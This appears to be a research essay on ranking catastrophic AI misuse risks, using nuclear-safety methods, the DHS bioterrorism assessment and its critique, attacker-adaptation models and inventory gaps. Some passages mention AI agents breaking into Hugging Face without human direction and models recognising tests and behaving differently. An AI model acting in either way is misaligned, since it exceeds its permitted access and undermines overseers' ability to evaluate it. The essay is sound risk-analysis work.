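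Many small effects could add up to a large risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that conventional attacks kill 20,000 people a year and AI raises this by 5 per cent. The extra 1,000 deaths a year equal the expected annual deaths from a biological attack that would kill 10 million people and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. OpenAI's criteria would include the biological attack and exclude the conventional ones, because no single conventional attack would be severe enough. That is sensible for a company preparing for catastrophes, but a police force shouldn't use the same list to set its own priorities.

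### Thresholds and revisions

Once OpenAI tracks an ability, it sets two thresholds, High and Critical, that trigger stronger safeguards. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model was the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. This means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Because the thresholds describe abilities rather than risks, a Critical rating for cybersecurity doesn't show that cyberattacks pose more risk than a biological ability rated High.

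The criteria may change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework after its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When OpenAI classified Astra two weeks later, its announcement still linked to the 2025 revision. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for each stage of a model's life, under which developers contain models during research, test and monitor them during internal use, and guard against misuse once outsiders have access. A list built around attackers can miss harm that a model causes while its developer is testing it, as the breach showed.

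In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind instead identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then works back to the minimum abilities a model would need to cause that harm. This method resembles a fault tree and has the same weakness, because a path that nobody foresees produces no threshold. The September 2025 version covers misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation, a category OpenAI had dropped five months earlier. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons, and for AI that can automate AI research.

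### What European and Californian rules require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to the methods of reactor analysts. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models and asks developers to identify "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks such as those to public health, safety and fundamental rights.

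Developers who sign must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. They must also search for others through a structured process. For every risk they identify, they must write scenarios, build a risk model with state-of-the-art methods, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. They then compare the result with acceptance criteria they set themselves.

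The code leaves developers a lot of freedom at each step. They choose how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, and they may report their estimates as a probability distribution, a score or a risk matrix. Two companies could therefore follow the code and rank the same risks differently. But the fixed list prevents a company from ignoring an entire category. For example, a signatory has to assess manipulation even if its own policy doesn't cover it.

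California's SB 53 requires less analysis. The largest developers must publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how they reduce that risk. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessment when they release a new model. The law doesn't require them to write scenarios, estimate probabilities or rank risks, but it does require them to follow their published framework, so outsiders can check their actions against it.

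The law defines catastrophic risk by its threshold for casualties and damage and a short list of causes. The list includes expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks count only if the model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. The table compares how four of these documents treat the main types of misuse.

| Type of misuse | OpenAI's framework | DeepMind's framework | EU Code | SB 53 |
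|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked | Covered | Required | Covered |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | Covered | Required | Covered |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Covered | Required | Only if the model acts without meaningful oversight |
| Mass manipulation | Dropped in 2025 | Covered | Required | Not covered |
| Conventional attacks planned by people | Not tracked | Not covered | Only if the developer identifies them | Not covered |

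All four prioritize chemical and biological weapons, but they didn't choose independently. Companies, officials and researchers read one another's work and consult many of the same experts.

### Predicting the first attack

Researchers can test such priorities by making predictions and comparing them with events. In October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock et al., 2026). In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a disaster has happened and ask what led to it. The paper describes two hypothetical attacks and makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack by terrorists using AI might occur. It also examines which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack.

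Casper discussed the work in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*. The team counts an attack as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, the same thresholds as SB 53. Casper expects the attackers to use either an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, or a closed model with poor safeguards. He argues that a developer who controls all access to a model can make consistent misuse very difficult by combining many protections, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests and monitoring its users. A developer has far fewer reliable protections for a model that people run on their own computers.

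If Casper is right, how attackers get access to a model deserves as much attention as the type of weapon. A company can protect its own model well and still leave most of the risk in place, because attackers can use someone else's. He said that open models usually lag about six months behind closed ones, and that by around Christmas an open model might match the cyber abilities of the leading closed models of mid-2026. A major attack using a well-protected closed model would count against his prediction.

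However, the predictions cover only cyber, biological and chemical attacks, so they are a poor test of whether developers chose the right types of attack. If terrorists used a chatbot to plan a bombing that killed 200 people, the attack would pass the threshold for deaths and would be evidence that developers had given conventional attacks too little attention. But it would not confirm or refute a prediction about how a biological attack would happen.

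The first attack would also be better evidence of which kind of attack is more frequent than of which carries more total risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that major cyberattacks by terrorists happen at random 0.05 times a year and major biological attacks 0.005 times a year. The chance that a cyberattack comes first is 0.05/0.055, or 91 per cent. If the average biological attack killed a thousand times as many people as the average cyberattack, biological attacks would still account for 99 per cent of the expected deaths. A government that reordered its priorities in response to the first attack could neglect the larger risk.

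## Does the ranking hold when attackers adapt?

When a government strengthens its defences against one kind of attack, terrorists may switch to another. Accidents don't respond in this way. Buying a better pump for a reactor doesn't make its relief valve more likely to stick, so an analyst can estimate how often the valve sticks without knowing what the owner will buy next. But an attacker can compare how well several pathways are defended and change plans when the defences change. The probability of a misuse pathway therefore depends partly on the defences against it and against the alternatives.

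In this invented example, pathway A succeeds 30 per cent of the time and pathway B 20 per cent. Either causes 100 units of harm if it succeeds. One attacker will make one attempt and picks the better pathway, which is A, so the expected harm is 30. A new safeguard then cuts A's success rate to 5 per cent:

```
fixed choice:     attacker still uses A     0.05 × 100 = 5
adaptive choice:  attacker switches to B    0.20 × 100 = 20
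```

In the fixed-choice model, the safeguard prevents 25 units of harm, but it prevents only 10 if the attacker switches to B. A cheaper safeguard that cut A's success rate to just under 20 per cent would have prevented as much harm, because the attacker would already prefer B. The ranking has also changed, since B now accounts for all of the risk although B itself has not changed.

The usual tests of a ranking can miss this. Before the safeguard, raising B's success rate from 20 to 25 per cent doesn't change the result, so a one-at-a-time test would suggest that B doesn't matter. Importance measures also depend on how the attacker responds. In the fixed-choice model, A's Fussell-Vesely importance is 100 per cent, because the risk would vanish if A always failed. In the adaptive model it is one third, because the attacker would switch to B and the risk would fall only from 30 to 20.

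Giving each choice a probability does not solve the problem. An analyst who thinks the attacker has a 60 per cent chance of choosing A and a 40 per cent chance of choosing B would calculate a risk of 26 before the safeguard and 11 after it. To get 11, the analyst has to assume that the attacker would still choose A 60 per cent of the time, even though A now succeeds only a quarter as often as B.

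### The bioterrorism risk assessment of 2006

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) assigned probabilities of this kind to attackers' choices in its first bioterrorism risk assessment, which it completed in January 2006, according to the National Research Council, an advisory body. A committee of the council reviewed the method at DHS's request and published its findings in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008).

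The assessment ranked 28 biological agents by the expected number of deaths from each. DHS took its approach from reactor safety and cited NUREG-1150, the study of five nuclear plants, as a basic reference. The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* describes the assessment's event tree, which had 17 stages, starting with how often a group would try to attack. Twelve stages were choices by the attackers, such as which agent to use and what type of place to attack. The other five were opportunities for the authorities to stop or detect the attack.

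Every outcome at every stage had a probability, whether a decision or luck determined it. DHS obtained these probabilities from experts and multiplied them along each path. The tree allowed up to 350 million paths for each agent, though many ended early because the attack failed or the authorities stopped it. One agent had 1,184 scenarios, and the agent with the most had 192,928. To represent uncertainty, DHS generated 500 versions of each agent's tree, drawing the probabilities from the experts' ranges.

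Despite this detail, the tree did not show how attackers would respond to a new defence. If the government stockpiled a vaccine against one agent, the expected deaths from that agent would fall. But the tree's probability that terrorists would choose that agent, or any of the other 27, would stay the same unless DHS asked the experts again.

DHS also scaled the results so that the average risks of all 28 agents added up to 1, without reporting the number it had divided by. The committee thought this made the results unfit for choosing defences. For example, a programme that halved the expected deaths from every agent would leave all 28 scaled figures unchanged.

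### What the review recommended

The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* objected mainly that DHS had modelled attackers' deliberate decisions as random events, estimating the probability of each decision without regard to how much damage the attack might do. The report cited the attacks of September 2001 as evidence that terrorists choose means and targets likely to produce the results they want. Terrorists may also move to more vulnerable targets when security improves, or change their method, for example from hijacking aircraft to bombing them.

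The committee wanted DHS to use other models in addition to event trees. But it advised against basing any decisions on the 2006 assessment until DHS had corrected the faults, because the rankings were probably biased by an amount that nobody could assess.

Its simplest suggestion was red teaming, in which people play the attackers and try to win. This is a fairly cheap way to find what defenders have overlooked, but it does not show how to divide a budget between defences.

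A decision tree goes further with little change to the original model. Wherever the attacker has a choice, the analyst removes the probabilities and assumes that the attacker takes the branch with the greatest expected damage. In the invented example, expected damage is then 30 before the safeguard and 20 after it. The committee's version also drops the stage for attack frequency. Its results therefore apply to a single attempt and can't be compared with the yearly risk of an earthquake unless the analyst separately estimates how often attacks occur.

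An attacker-defender model also includes the defender's choices. In the version developed for the review, the defender first invests in defences, the attacker sees them and chooses an attack, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever is already in place. If *h* is the expected harm from attack *a* against defences *d*, and *r* is the most that the response can subtract from it, the defender looks for:

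```
min over d of { max over a of [ h(d, a) - r(d, a) ] }
```

Suppose the money for the safeguard on A could instead cut A's success rate to 15 per cent and B's to 12 per cent. With no further response, the attacker's best option would then be worth 15, compared with 20 if the defender spends everything on A. Under the fixed-choice model, spending everything on A would look better, because that model compares 15 with 5.

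The same model can help decide what to keep secret. Suppose there are no safeguards, but an emergency response could cut the expected harm from A from 30 to 10. An attacker who knows this will choose B and cause 20, while one who doesn't will choose A and cause 10. Secrecy therefore prevents 10 units of harm. If the response cut A only to 25, the attacker would choose A either way, so secrecy would not reduce the harm.

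The review's game-theory model draws many random values for the harm from each combination of attack and defence, and counts how often each decision is best. This keeps a threat from being overlooked just because its average is slightly lower than another's, as does calculating the probability that a scenario ranks first.

### Can experts allow for what attackers will do?

DHS (2008) responded to a draft of the review by saying that intelligence analysts had discussed terrorists' goals and decisions before giving their probabilities, so the estimates already reflected the adversary's intelligence. A committee member had defended this possibility at a 2007 meeting. The draft said that the assessment "does not consider intelligent adversaries", while the published review says that it "does not properly model" them.

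The DHS argument reasonably supports the ranking as it stood when the analysts made their estimates. It doesn't show whether the ranking would hold after a new defence was introduced, because the analysts' probabilities described attackers facing the existing defences. DHS also reported that a simpler method, which scored the agents on several criteria, had confirmed 75 to 80 per cent of its priorities. That agreement is little evidence about adaptation unless the simpler method allowed for it. DHS later promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in future assessments.

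Barry Ezell, Steve Bennett and colleagues defended event trees more fully in a 2010 article, *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. Bennett had managed the DHS assessment. They argued that event trees are a useful way to turn the limited information held by intelligence agencies into estimates, in conjunction with other models of how terrorists behave. Every probability depends on what the analyst knows, they wrote, and probabilities for terrorists are not fundamentally different in this respect from those for storms or machines. They recommended expected consequences as a first indicator of risk, calculated as:

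```
risk = probability of attack × probability of success × consequences
```

Brown and Cox (2011) disagreed in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, arguing that an attacker may act on the defender's own analysis. Suppose the attacker sees a ranking of five attacks from most to least likely. If the attacker avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they are too difficult, he chooses the third and the ranking is wrong. If an unsure attacker instead copies whichever attack the defender thinks most likely to succeed, the ranking is right only because the attacker followed it, and a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

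Keeping the ranking secret would prevent both problems, but the attacker may still learn things the defender doesn't know. Brown and Cox give a hypothetical example with two possible attacks, which could be on two ports, East and West. An attack on East has a 30 per cent chance of success, and one on West has a 60 per cent chance. A successful attack on either would kill a million people. The defender can protect one port heavily, cutting the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, cutting the deaths at either to 200,000. The protection doesn't change the attack's chance of success, which is all the attacker cares about.

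If the attacker can find out beforehand whether the attack on West would work, they will choose West 60 per cent of the time and otherwise try East. The expected deaths are then:

```
protect West heavily:  0.6 × 100,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 180,000
protect both lightly:  0.6 × 200,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 200,000   = 144,000
```

The table applies the same assumptions to attackers who can investigate both ports and to attackers who can't investigate either. As in Brown and Cox's example, an attacker who learns that both attacks would work chooses East.

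| Defence | Attacker investigates neither port | Investigates West | Investigates both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect East heavily | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Protect West heavily | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Protect both lightly | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

An analyst who uses only the original probabilities would predict an attack on West and put all the protection there. That is the best choice if the attacker can't investigate, but it leads to the worst result, 342,000 deaths, if the attacker can investigate both ports. Protecting both ports lightly never leads to more than 144,000 deaths. When the defender can't tell which case is true, Brown and Cox recommend this kind of robust decision, which limits the worst expected loss across everything the attacker might know.

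Records of past attacks can mislead in a similar way, because they reflect who chose each method. Brown and Cox illustrate this with invented data on two methods, here called X and Y:

| Attackers | Successes with X | Successes with Y |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

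Y works better than X for both groups, and X has the higher overall rate only because elite attackers nearly always use it. A defender who sees only the last row would strengthen the defences against X. If that pushed elite attackers to Y, their success rate would rise from 50 to 91 per cent.

Ezell responded in a letter that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have. They are right, and a single example is enough to show that the formula can give bad advice, though not how often it does. In their example, the conventional recommendation to protect West is correct if the attacker's research can't change the odds much.

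Brown and Cox also cite Philip Tetlock's research to support their claim that expert forecasts of political and military events tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses. If experts are that unreliable, alternatives to event trees also have a problem, because they still need estimates of how often each attack would succeed. Defenders can test some of those estimates, for example by running an exercise, but they have no similar test for an attacker's intentions.

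### What does the attacker want?

The decision tree and the attacker-defender model replace the probability of each choice with an assumption about the attacker's aims. The committee assumed that the attacker tries to maximize whatever the defender tries to minimize, such as deaths, and cited a captured al-Qaeda training manual as evidence.

DHS called this assumption unrealistic. A biological attack has many complicated steps, and even the US government, after a decade of work on computer models, could not always predict the consequences. Terrorists would choose the attack they *believed* would do the most damage, and their aims might be too complex to express as a single quantity. Modeling this properly would require data on attackers' beliefs, which DHS said did not exist.

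The committee regarded the assumption as cautious because an attacker with any other aim would do no more expected damage than the model predicts. This is true if the list of attacks is complete and the estimates are right, but the model may still not have chosen the best defence.

The example of the two ports shows why. Suppose the attacker can't investigate either port but can see how well the government protects them. An attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible will respond to heavy protection at West by attacking East, where the expected deaths are 300,000. Light protection at both ports limits this to 120,000. An attacker who only wants to succeed, however, will attack West even if it is heavily protected, and heavy protection there would cut the expected deaths to 60,000. If the government protects both ports lightly to guard against the first attacker but faces the second,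 it should expect twice as many deaths as it would with heavy protection at West.

Later methods treat the attacker's aims as uncertain. In *Defender - Attacker Decision Tree Analysis to Combat Terrorism*, Garcia and von Winterfeldt (2016) assume that defenders make the best available choice. They do not assume this of attackers, and instead represent the defender's limited knowledge of the attackers' motives. Detlof von Winterfeldt was also one of Ezell's co-authors in 2010, so the two sides of the dispute were closer than their language suggests. Rios and Rios Insua work on adversarial risk analysis, which forecasts the attacker's actions to support the defender's decision.

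In the example of pathways A and B, an analyst might estimate that after the safeguard there is a 70 per cent chance that the attacker switches to B, a 20 per cent chance that they persist with A because they lack the skills for B, and a 10 per cent chance that they give up. The expected harm is then:

```
0.7 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 15
```

These percentages are guesses, like those in the 2006 event tree, but they depend on the safeguard, so the analyst has to estimate them again for each one. This takes more work but avoids assuming that nobody will switch. If the percentages are too uncertain to use, the analyst can still report the results for a fixed attacker (5) and an adaptive one (20), and check whether the same safeguard is best in both cases.

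Some defences help whichever attack the attacker chooses. The committee said that measures such as better communications and recovery plans could reduce the consequences of biological, chemical and radioactive attacks alike. If such a measure cut the harm from both A and B by a third, the risk would fall from 30 to 20. That is the same benefit as the safeguard on A, but it doesn't depend on predicting which attack the attacker will choose.

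### Moving to a less guarded AI model

Models of AI misuse have much the same weakness as the 2006 assessment. Jackson and colleagues write that most of them are snapshots of one likely attack against defences that the analyst assumes will stay the same. Attackers and defenders may respond to each other within hours during a single attack, and both change their methods from month to month. One representative attack may therefore be a poor guide to the risk over a whole year.

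Analysts could let the variables change over time and add rules for how defenders respond. They could also use agent-based modelling, which simulates many attackers and defenders acting and reacting separately. Both approaches would require many more estimates from experts. A less demanding option is to keep the simple models and update them often, but participants in the workshop behind the paper doubted that the field had enough people and money to keep up.

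The choice of AI model is one place where switching could make a large difference. In SaferAI's ransomware example, safeguards that stopped four criminal groups in five would cut the damage added by AI from about $155 million a year to about $31 million, if those groups carried on without AI. Suppose instead that they all switch to a less guarded model that gives them half as much uplift:

```
groups that get past the safeguards:  0.2 × $155 million       = $31 million
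groups that switch models:            0.8 × 0.5 × $155 million = $62 million
total added damage                                             = $93 million
```

The safeguards then prevent 40 per cent of the added damage instead of 80 per cent. If the other model became as capable as the protected one, the safeguards would prevent none of it. The share of groups that switch and the uplift they get are invented, but the direction of the effect fits Casper's expectation, in the Belfer Center's pre-mortem, that terrorists will use open-weight or poorly protected models. To estimate the real effect, analysts would need to know which other models attackers can get and how much worse those models are for each step of an attack, and tests of one developer's model can't provide that information.

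Switching also affects what each developer gains from its own safeguards. The National Research Council's committee described a similar problem in airline security. In 1988, terrorists checked in a bag containing a bomb in Malta, where security was minimal. Frankfurt and London did not inspect the bag because each airport assumed that Malta had, and the bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103. The committee noted that when one organisation's safety depends on others, it may see little point in paying for security that others neglect. All of them can then end up unprotected, even though each would be better off if all had paid.

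Suppose two developers offer equally capable models and attackers use whichever is less guarded. If only one developer adds safeguards, the attackers move to the other model and the total risk stays the same, but if both add them, the risk falls. Each developer could correctly calculate that its safeguards alone would not reduce the risk, and a regulator who added up the two results would wrongly conclude that safeguards on both models would not reduce it either.

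## What fails when the inventory is missing or wrong?

If a pathway is not on the list, an analyst cannot ask whether attackers will switch to it. The list depends on the inventory, so a gap or mistake in the inventory can remove a scenario before anyone estimates its frequency. The nuclear industry has long experience with this problem, which is called completeness uncertainty.

### The drum that burst

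On 14 February 2014, a drum burst at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository for transuranic waste in New Mexico. No one had dropped or hit the drum. A technical team appointed by the Department of Energy (2015) traced the release to a reaction between chemically incompatible materials inside it, Drum 68660. Workers at Los Alamos had packed the drum with nitrate salts, which help other materials burn, and a wheat-based cat litter, which can burn.

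According to the Department of Energy's *Radiological Release Event at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP)* (2015), 21 people tested positive for low levels of internal contamination, and monitoring found traces of plutonium and americium outside the site. Some radioactive material had escaped directly into the environment through an exhaust duct. The investigators concluded that the release above ground was preventable.

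Even a completely accurate record of the drum's radioactivity could have given no warning of the accident, because the danger came from the chemistry of the packing. The repository's rules excluded waste that could ignite or react. An analyst who assumed the drums complied with those rules would have thought this accident very unlikely.

A wrong inventory can therefore hide an entire scenario. It can also distort the source term, as Mueller and colleagues had warned. Their formula for breaches counts only handling accidents, so it leaves out drums that break open without being handled.

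Suppose, with invented numbers, that a store holds 10,000 drums and handling breaks two of them a year. Suppose also that 500 of the drums contain the same bad mixture, because the same workers packed them by the same procedure, and that each of these has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bursting each year. That adds one burst every two years on average. If a burst releases 100 times as much as a handling breach, bursts account for 96 per cent of the expected release. An analyst who didn't know about the mixture could vary the handling rate in thousands of simulations and never find the dominant scenario.

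### The review of the Reactor Safety Study

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 had a much better inventory because its team could inspect the two reactors it modelled. But critics attacked its calculations so strongly that in 1977 the NRC appointed seven specialists, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study. The group included critics and defenders of the study, as well as people who had not been involved.

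Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the Reactor Safety Study a conscientious and honest effort and a substantial advance. They judged event trees and fault trees sound and wanted the NRC to use them more. They also thought the study had done well at mapping how accidents could develop and showing which kinds mattered most. But they criticized the NRC for paying too little attention to the small coolant leaks, ordinary disturbances and human errors that the study had found important.

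Lewis and colleagues had much less confidence in the absolute numbers. They could not tell whether the study's probability of a core melt was too high or too low, because it contained errors in both directions. For example, Rasmussen's team gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident, which raised the estimate, but may also have underestimated how often one cause disables several systems, which would have lowered it. The team had put the uncertainty in its result at a factor of five. The reviewers were certain this was too small but could not say by how much.

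One of their examples was the calculation for control rods, which shut a reactor down. The team needed the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail, and each rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. It calculated a lower bound by assuming that the rods fail independently, and an upper bound by assuming that in 1 per cent of cases in which one rod fails, they all do. It then took the geometric mean, the square root of the two bounds multiplied together:

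```
lower bound    = 0.0001 × 0.0001 × 0.0001   = 1 in a trillion
upper bound    = 0.01 × 0.0001              = 1 in a million
study's figure = √(lower bound × upper bound) = 1 in a billion
```

Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The lower bound is absurdly low, yet it lowers the answer by a factor of 1,000. The ordinary average of the two bounds is about 1 in 2 million, 500 times the study's figure. The reviewers preferred to report only the bounds when data are this poor.

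They thought a later NRC analysis, which treated the shutdown system as a whole, was far better than the study's elaborate calculation. It relied on a single failed test, in which nobody was harmed. The test, at an American-designed reactor in Germany, had found the system out of order, the only such failure in 659 reactor-years. If the system is tested monthly, a failure goes unnoticed for two weeks on average, so the system is unavailable for 1/659 × 2/52 of the time. It would therefore fail about 6 times in 100,000 when needed, four to five times the study's estimate.

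### Can an analysis ever be complete?

Lewis and colleagues considered it impossible in principle for an event tree or fault tree to be mathematically complete. They instead asked analysts to show, with reasonable assurance, that they had left out only small contributions to the risk.

The Reactor Safety Study did not meet that standard. It concluded that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed negligibly to the risk, and the review questioned this. NUREG-1150's figures for Peach Bottom later showed that the doubts about fires and earthquakes were well founded.

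The study also had an inventory problem, because Rasmussen's team had a reliable count of the reactors but had not checked what most of them contained. They examined two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others. They made some allowance for local population and weather but none for the extra uncertainty. Many reactors in 1975 lacked an automatic pump shutdown that, in the boiling water reactor the team studied, reduced the calculated probability of one type of core melt tenfold.

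The reviewers accepted that analysts have to use personal judgement where they have no data. They pointed out that racecourse odds are also only opinions, yet closely match the results over many races. But they worried about judgements on events nobody has experienced, such as the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel. Most kinds of catastrophic AI misuse are also events nobody has experienced. Experts may know a great deal about hacking or microbiology, but they have never been able to check a forecast about an AI-assisted epidemic against what happened.

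One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, went further than his colleagues. He doubted that analysts could use the method to show with high confidence that the frequency of core melts was much lower than the upper limit operating experience had already set.

Outsiders can often see what a team has overlooked, but the study made this difficult. Lewis and colleagues found it almost impossible to follow a calculation from beginning to end. The NRC also summarized a criticism that the study's staff had sometimes ignored or evaded sound comments from critics.

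The electricity industry disputed part of the review. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, written by the consultants Science Applications, Inc., argued that the study had most likely overestimated the average risk by a factor of 12. But it also estimated that the study's error bars were too small by a factor of 13, which is large enough to support Lewis on this point. Lewis said in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television programme *Nuclear Reactors* that he thought Rasmussen agreed with him too. According to *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981), another industry report concluded that the error bounds were perhaps understated but not necessarily "greatly understated".

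The NRC accepted the findings and told its staff to use probabilistic risk assessment cautiously, which one official remembered as having "a chilling effect". The method was out of favour for only two months, according to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). In March 1979 an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. It involved a small loss of coolant and operator mistakes, both of which the 1975 study had identified as important. The study was therefore useful for deciding where to look, even though its probabilities were unreliable.

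### Allowing for a flawed analysis

The review also described how, in principle, to include doubts about a model in the result. The analyst lists every possible model *M*, calculates the probability of failure P(M) under each, and weights it by Q(M), the probability that the model is right:

```
P = sum over all models of P(M) × Q(M)
```

This is valid only if the list includes every possibility and the models don't overlap, and nobody can make such a list for a reactor. *Probing the Improbable*, by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, proposes a simpler version in which the analysis is either sound or flawed.

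Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analysis puts the yearly risk of a disaster at one in a million. There is a 1 per cent chance that the analysis contains a serious error, and if it does, the risk is one in a thousand. The corrected risk is:

```
P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound)  × P(sound)
            + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

            = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01
            = about 0.000011
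```

That is 11 in a million, and 10 of the 11 come from the chance that the analysis is wrong. Lowering the calculated risk therefore does little unless an error also becomes less likely. If new safety equipment cut the calculated risk to one in a billion, the corrected figure would only fall from 11 to 10 in a million. If independent reviewers instead reduced the chance of a serious error to 0.1 per cent, it would fall to about 2 in a million.

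The correction can also change which scenario ranks higher. Suppose a familiar accident has a calculated risk of 5 in a million, and there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the calculation contains a serious error, in which case the risk is again one in a thousand. Its corrected risk is 6 in a million. The disaster in the first example had a fifth of the calculated risk, but its corrected risk is nearly twice as high because analysts understand it less well.

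The correction is weak because it depends heavily on the risk assumed if the analysis is flawed. Changing that figure from one in a thousand to one in 100,000 lowers the corrected risk to 1.1 in a million, and changing it to one in ten raises it to about 1,000 in a million. Anyone who wants a particular answer can get it by choosing a suitable figure, and an analyst who has just admitted to missing something has little basis for choosing.

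A flawed analysis may also have overestimated the risk, but this doesn't cancel out the danger of an underestimate, because a calculated risk of one in a million can be too high by at most one in a million and too low by a thousand times that amount. The formula therefore gives good reason to distrust very small calculated risks, but it is a poor way to find a better number.

### What would an inventory for AI misuse contain?

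An inventory for AI misuse would have to cover the AI models, the people who can use them, the attackers and their targets, the safeguards, and past incidents. Analysts know some of these much better than others.

| Entry | What analysts can find out | What they usually lack |
|---|---|---|
| Model capabilities | Benchmark scores and results of more realistic tests | How often an ability would lead to harm outside a test |
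| Access | Usage logs, if the developer runs the model itself | What people do with models they have downloaded |
| Attackers | Intelligence reports on known groups | Undetected groups, and people who have not yet attacked |
| Targets | Government lists of critical infrastructure | The current defences of each organisation |
| Safeguards | Developers' descriptions and test results | Which safeguards will fail against new methods |
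| Past incidents | Public databases and company reports | Unreported cases, and what AI contributed to the reported ones |

Capabilities are probably the best-documented entry, because developers and outside testers can run the same model repeatedly. But Jackson and colleagues say benchmarks are most useful for showing whether an ability exists. The experts at their 2026 workshop worried that developers might train models to do well on particular tests or leave out unfavourable results. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. The experts saw more promise in open-ended tests that are closer to real conditions, such as the cyber ranges of the UK's AI Security Institute.

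A test can also reveal more about what a model can do than about what it can't, because an attacker who gives the model better tools or instructions may succeed where the testers failed. An inspector can open a waste drum and list its contents, but nobody can list everything a general-purpose model can do, and the next version may be able to do more.

Attackers' methods are best documented for cyberattacks. Analysts can describe the steps of an attack with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques seen in real intrusions. Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for chemical and biological weapons, manipulation, or loss of control over AI. Without a shared catalogue, two teams studying the same biological attack may divide it into different steps and be unable to compare their results.

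Records of past incidents, the natural check on all the other entries, often don't identify the AI tools the attacker used. Databases of software flaws typically omit AI's part in an attack even when other sources have confirmed it, and estimates of the damage vary widely between sources. Developers also choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic describes the cases in its September 2026 misuse report as atypical. Such cases can show that a pathway exists, but counting them would not show how common it is.

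The record of attacks without AI is getting worse as well. To measure uplift, an analyst has to know how attackers would have done on their own. As attackers use AI for more of their ordinary work, often in ways that leave no trace, recent attacks that involved no AI become harder to find. Jackson and colleagues expect that researchers may eventually have to measure uplift by recruiting people and comparing how they perform with and without AI.

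An inventory can also omit a whole type of entry. No human attacker chose the target when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the incident fits none of the 240 combinations in the invented grid. Adding "AI system acting without instructions" as a sixth actor would create 48 more combinations.

The breach was not strictly misuse, because nobody deliberately used the agents to harm Hugging Face. A study of misuse can reasonably leave it out, as long as nobody reads the total as the whole risk from AI. But a company protecting its computers has to stop an intruder whether or not a person sent it, so a list sorted by human motives would be incomplete for that company.

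### Estimating the share of unseen types

Statisticians have a way of estimating how much a record has missed. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on breaking codes during the Second World War. It uses the number of types that appear exactly once:

```
chance that the next incident    number of types seen exactly once
is of an unseen type           = ---------------------------------
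                                   total number of incidents
```

In an invented database of 200 AI misuse incidents, 30 types appear only once. The formula gives 30/200, or about a 15 per cent chance that the next incident will be of a type not yet in the database.

We can see why this works by removing each incident from the database in turn and checking whether the other 199 include one of the same type. They do for 170 of the incidents. The remaining 30 are the only incidents of their type, so each would have looked new to someone who had seen all the others. If the next incident comes from the same source as the first 200, the chance that it is of a new type should also be about 30 in 200, or 15%.

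The estimate depends on how the analyst defines a type. If the analyst counted every attacked software product as a separate type, 120 of the 200 incidents might each be the only one of its type, and the estimate would rise to 60 per cent. If the analyst used only two types, fraud and cyberattack, the estimate would probably fall to zero.

It also assumes that the database is a random sample and that the mix of incidents stays the same. Neither assumption is likely to hold for AI misuse. Journalists report a new kind of attack more readily than the hundredth example of an old one, which inflates the share of types that appear only once. Attacks that victims conceal may never appear. A more capable model can also make possible attacks that could not have happened during the period the database covers.

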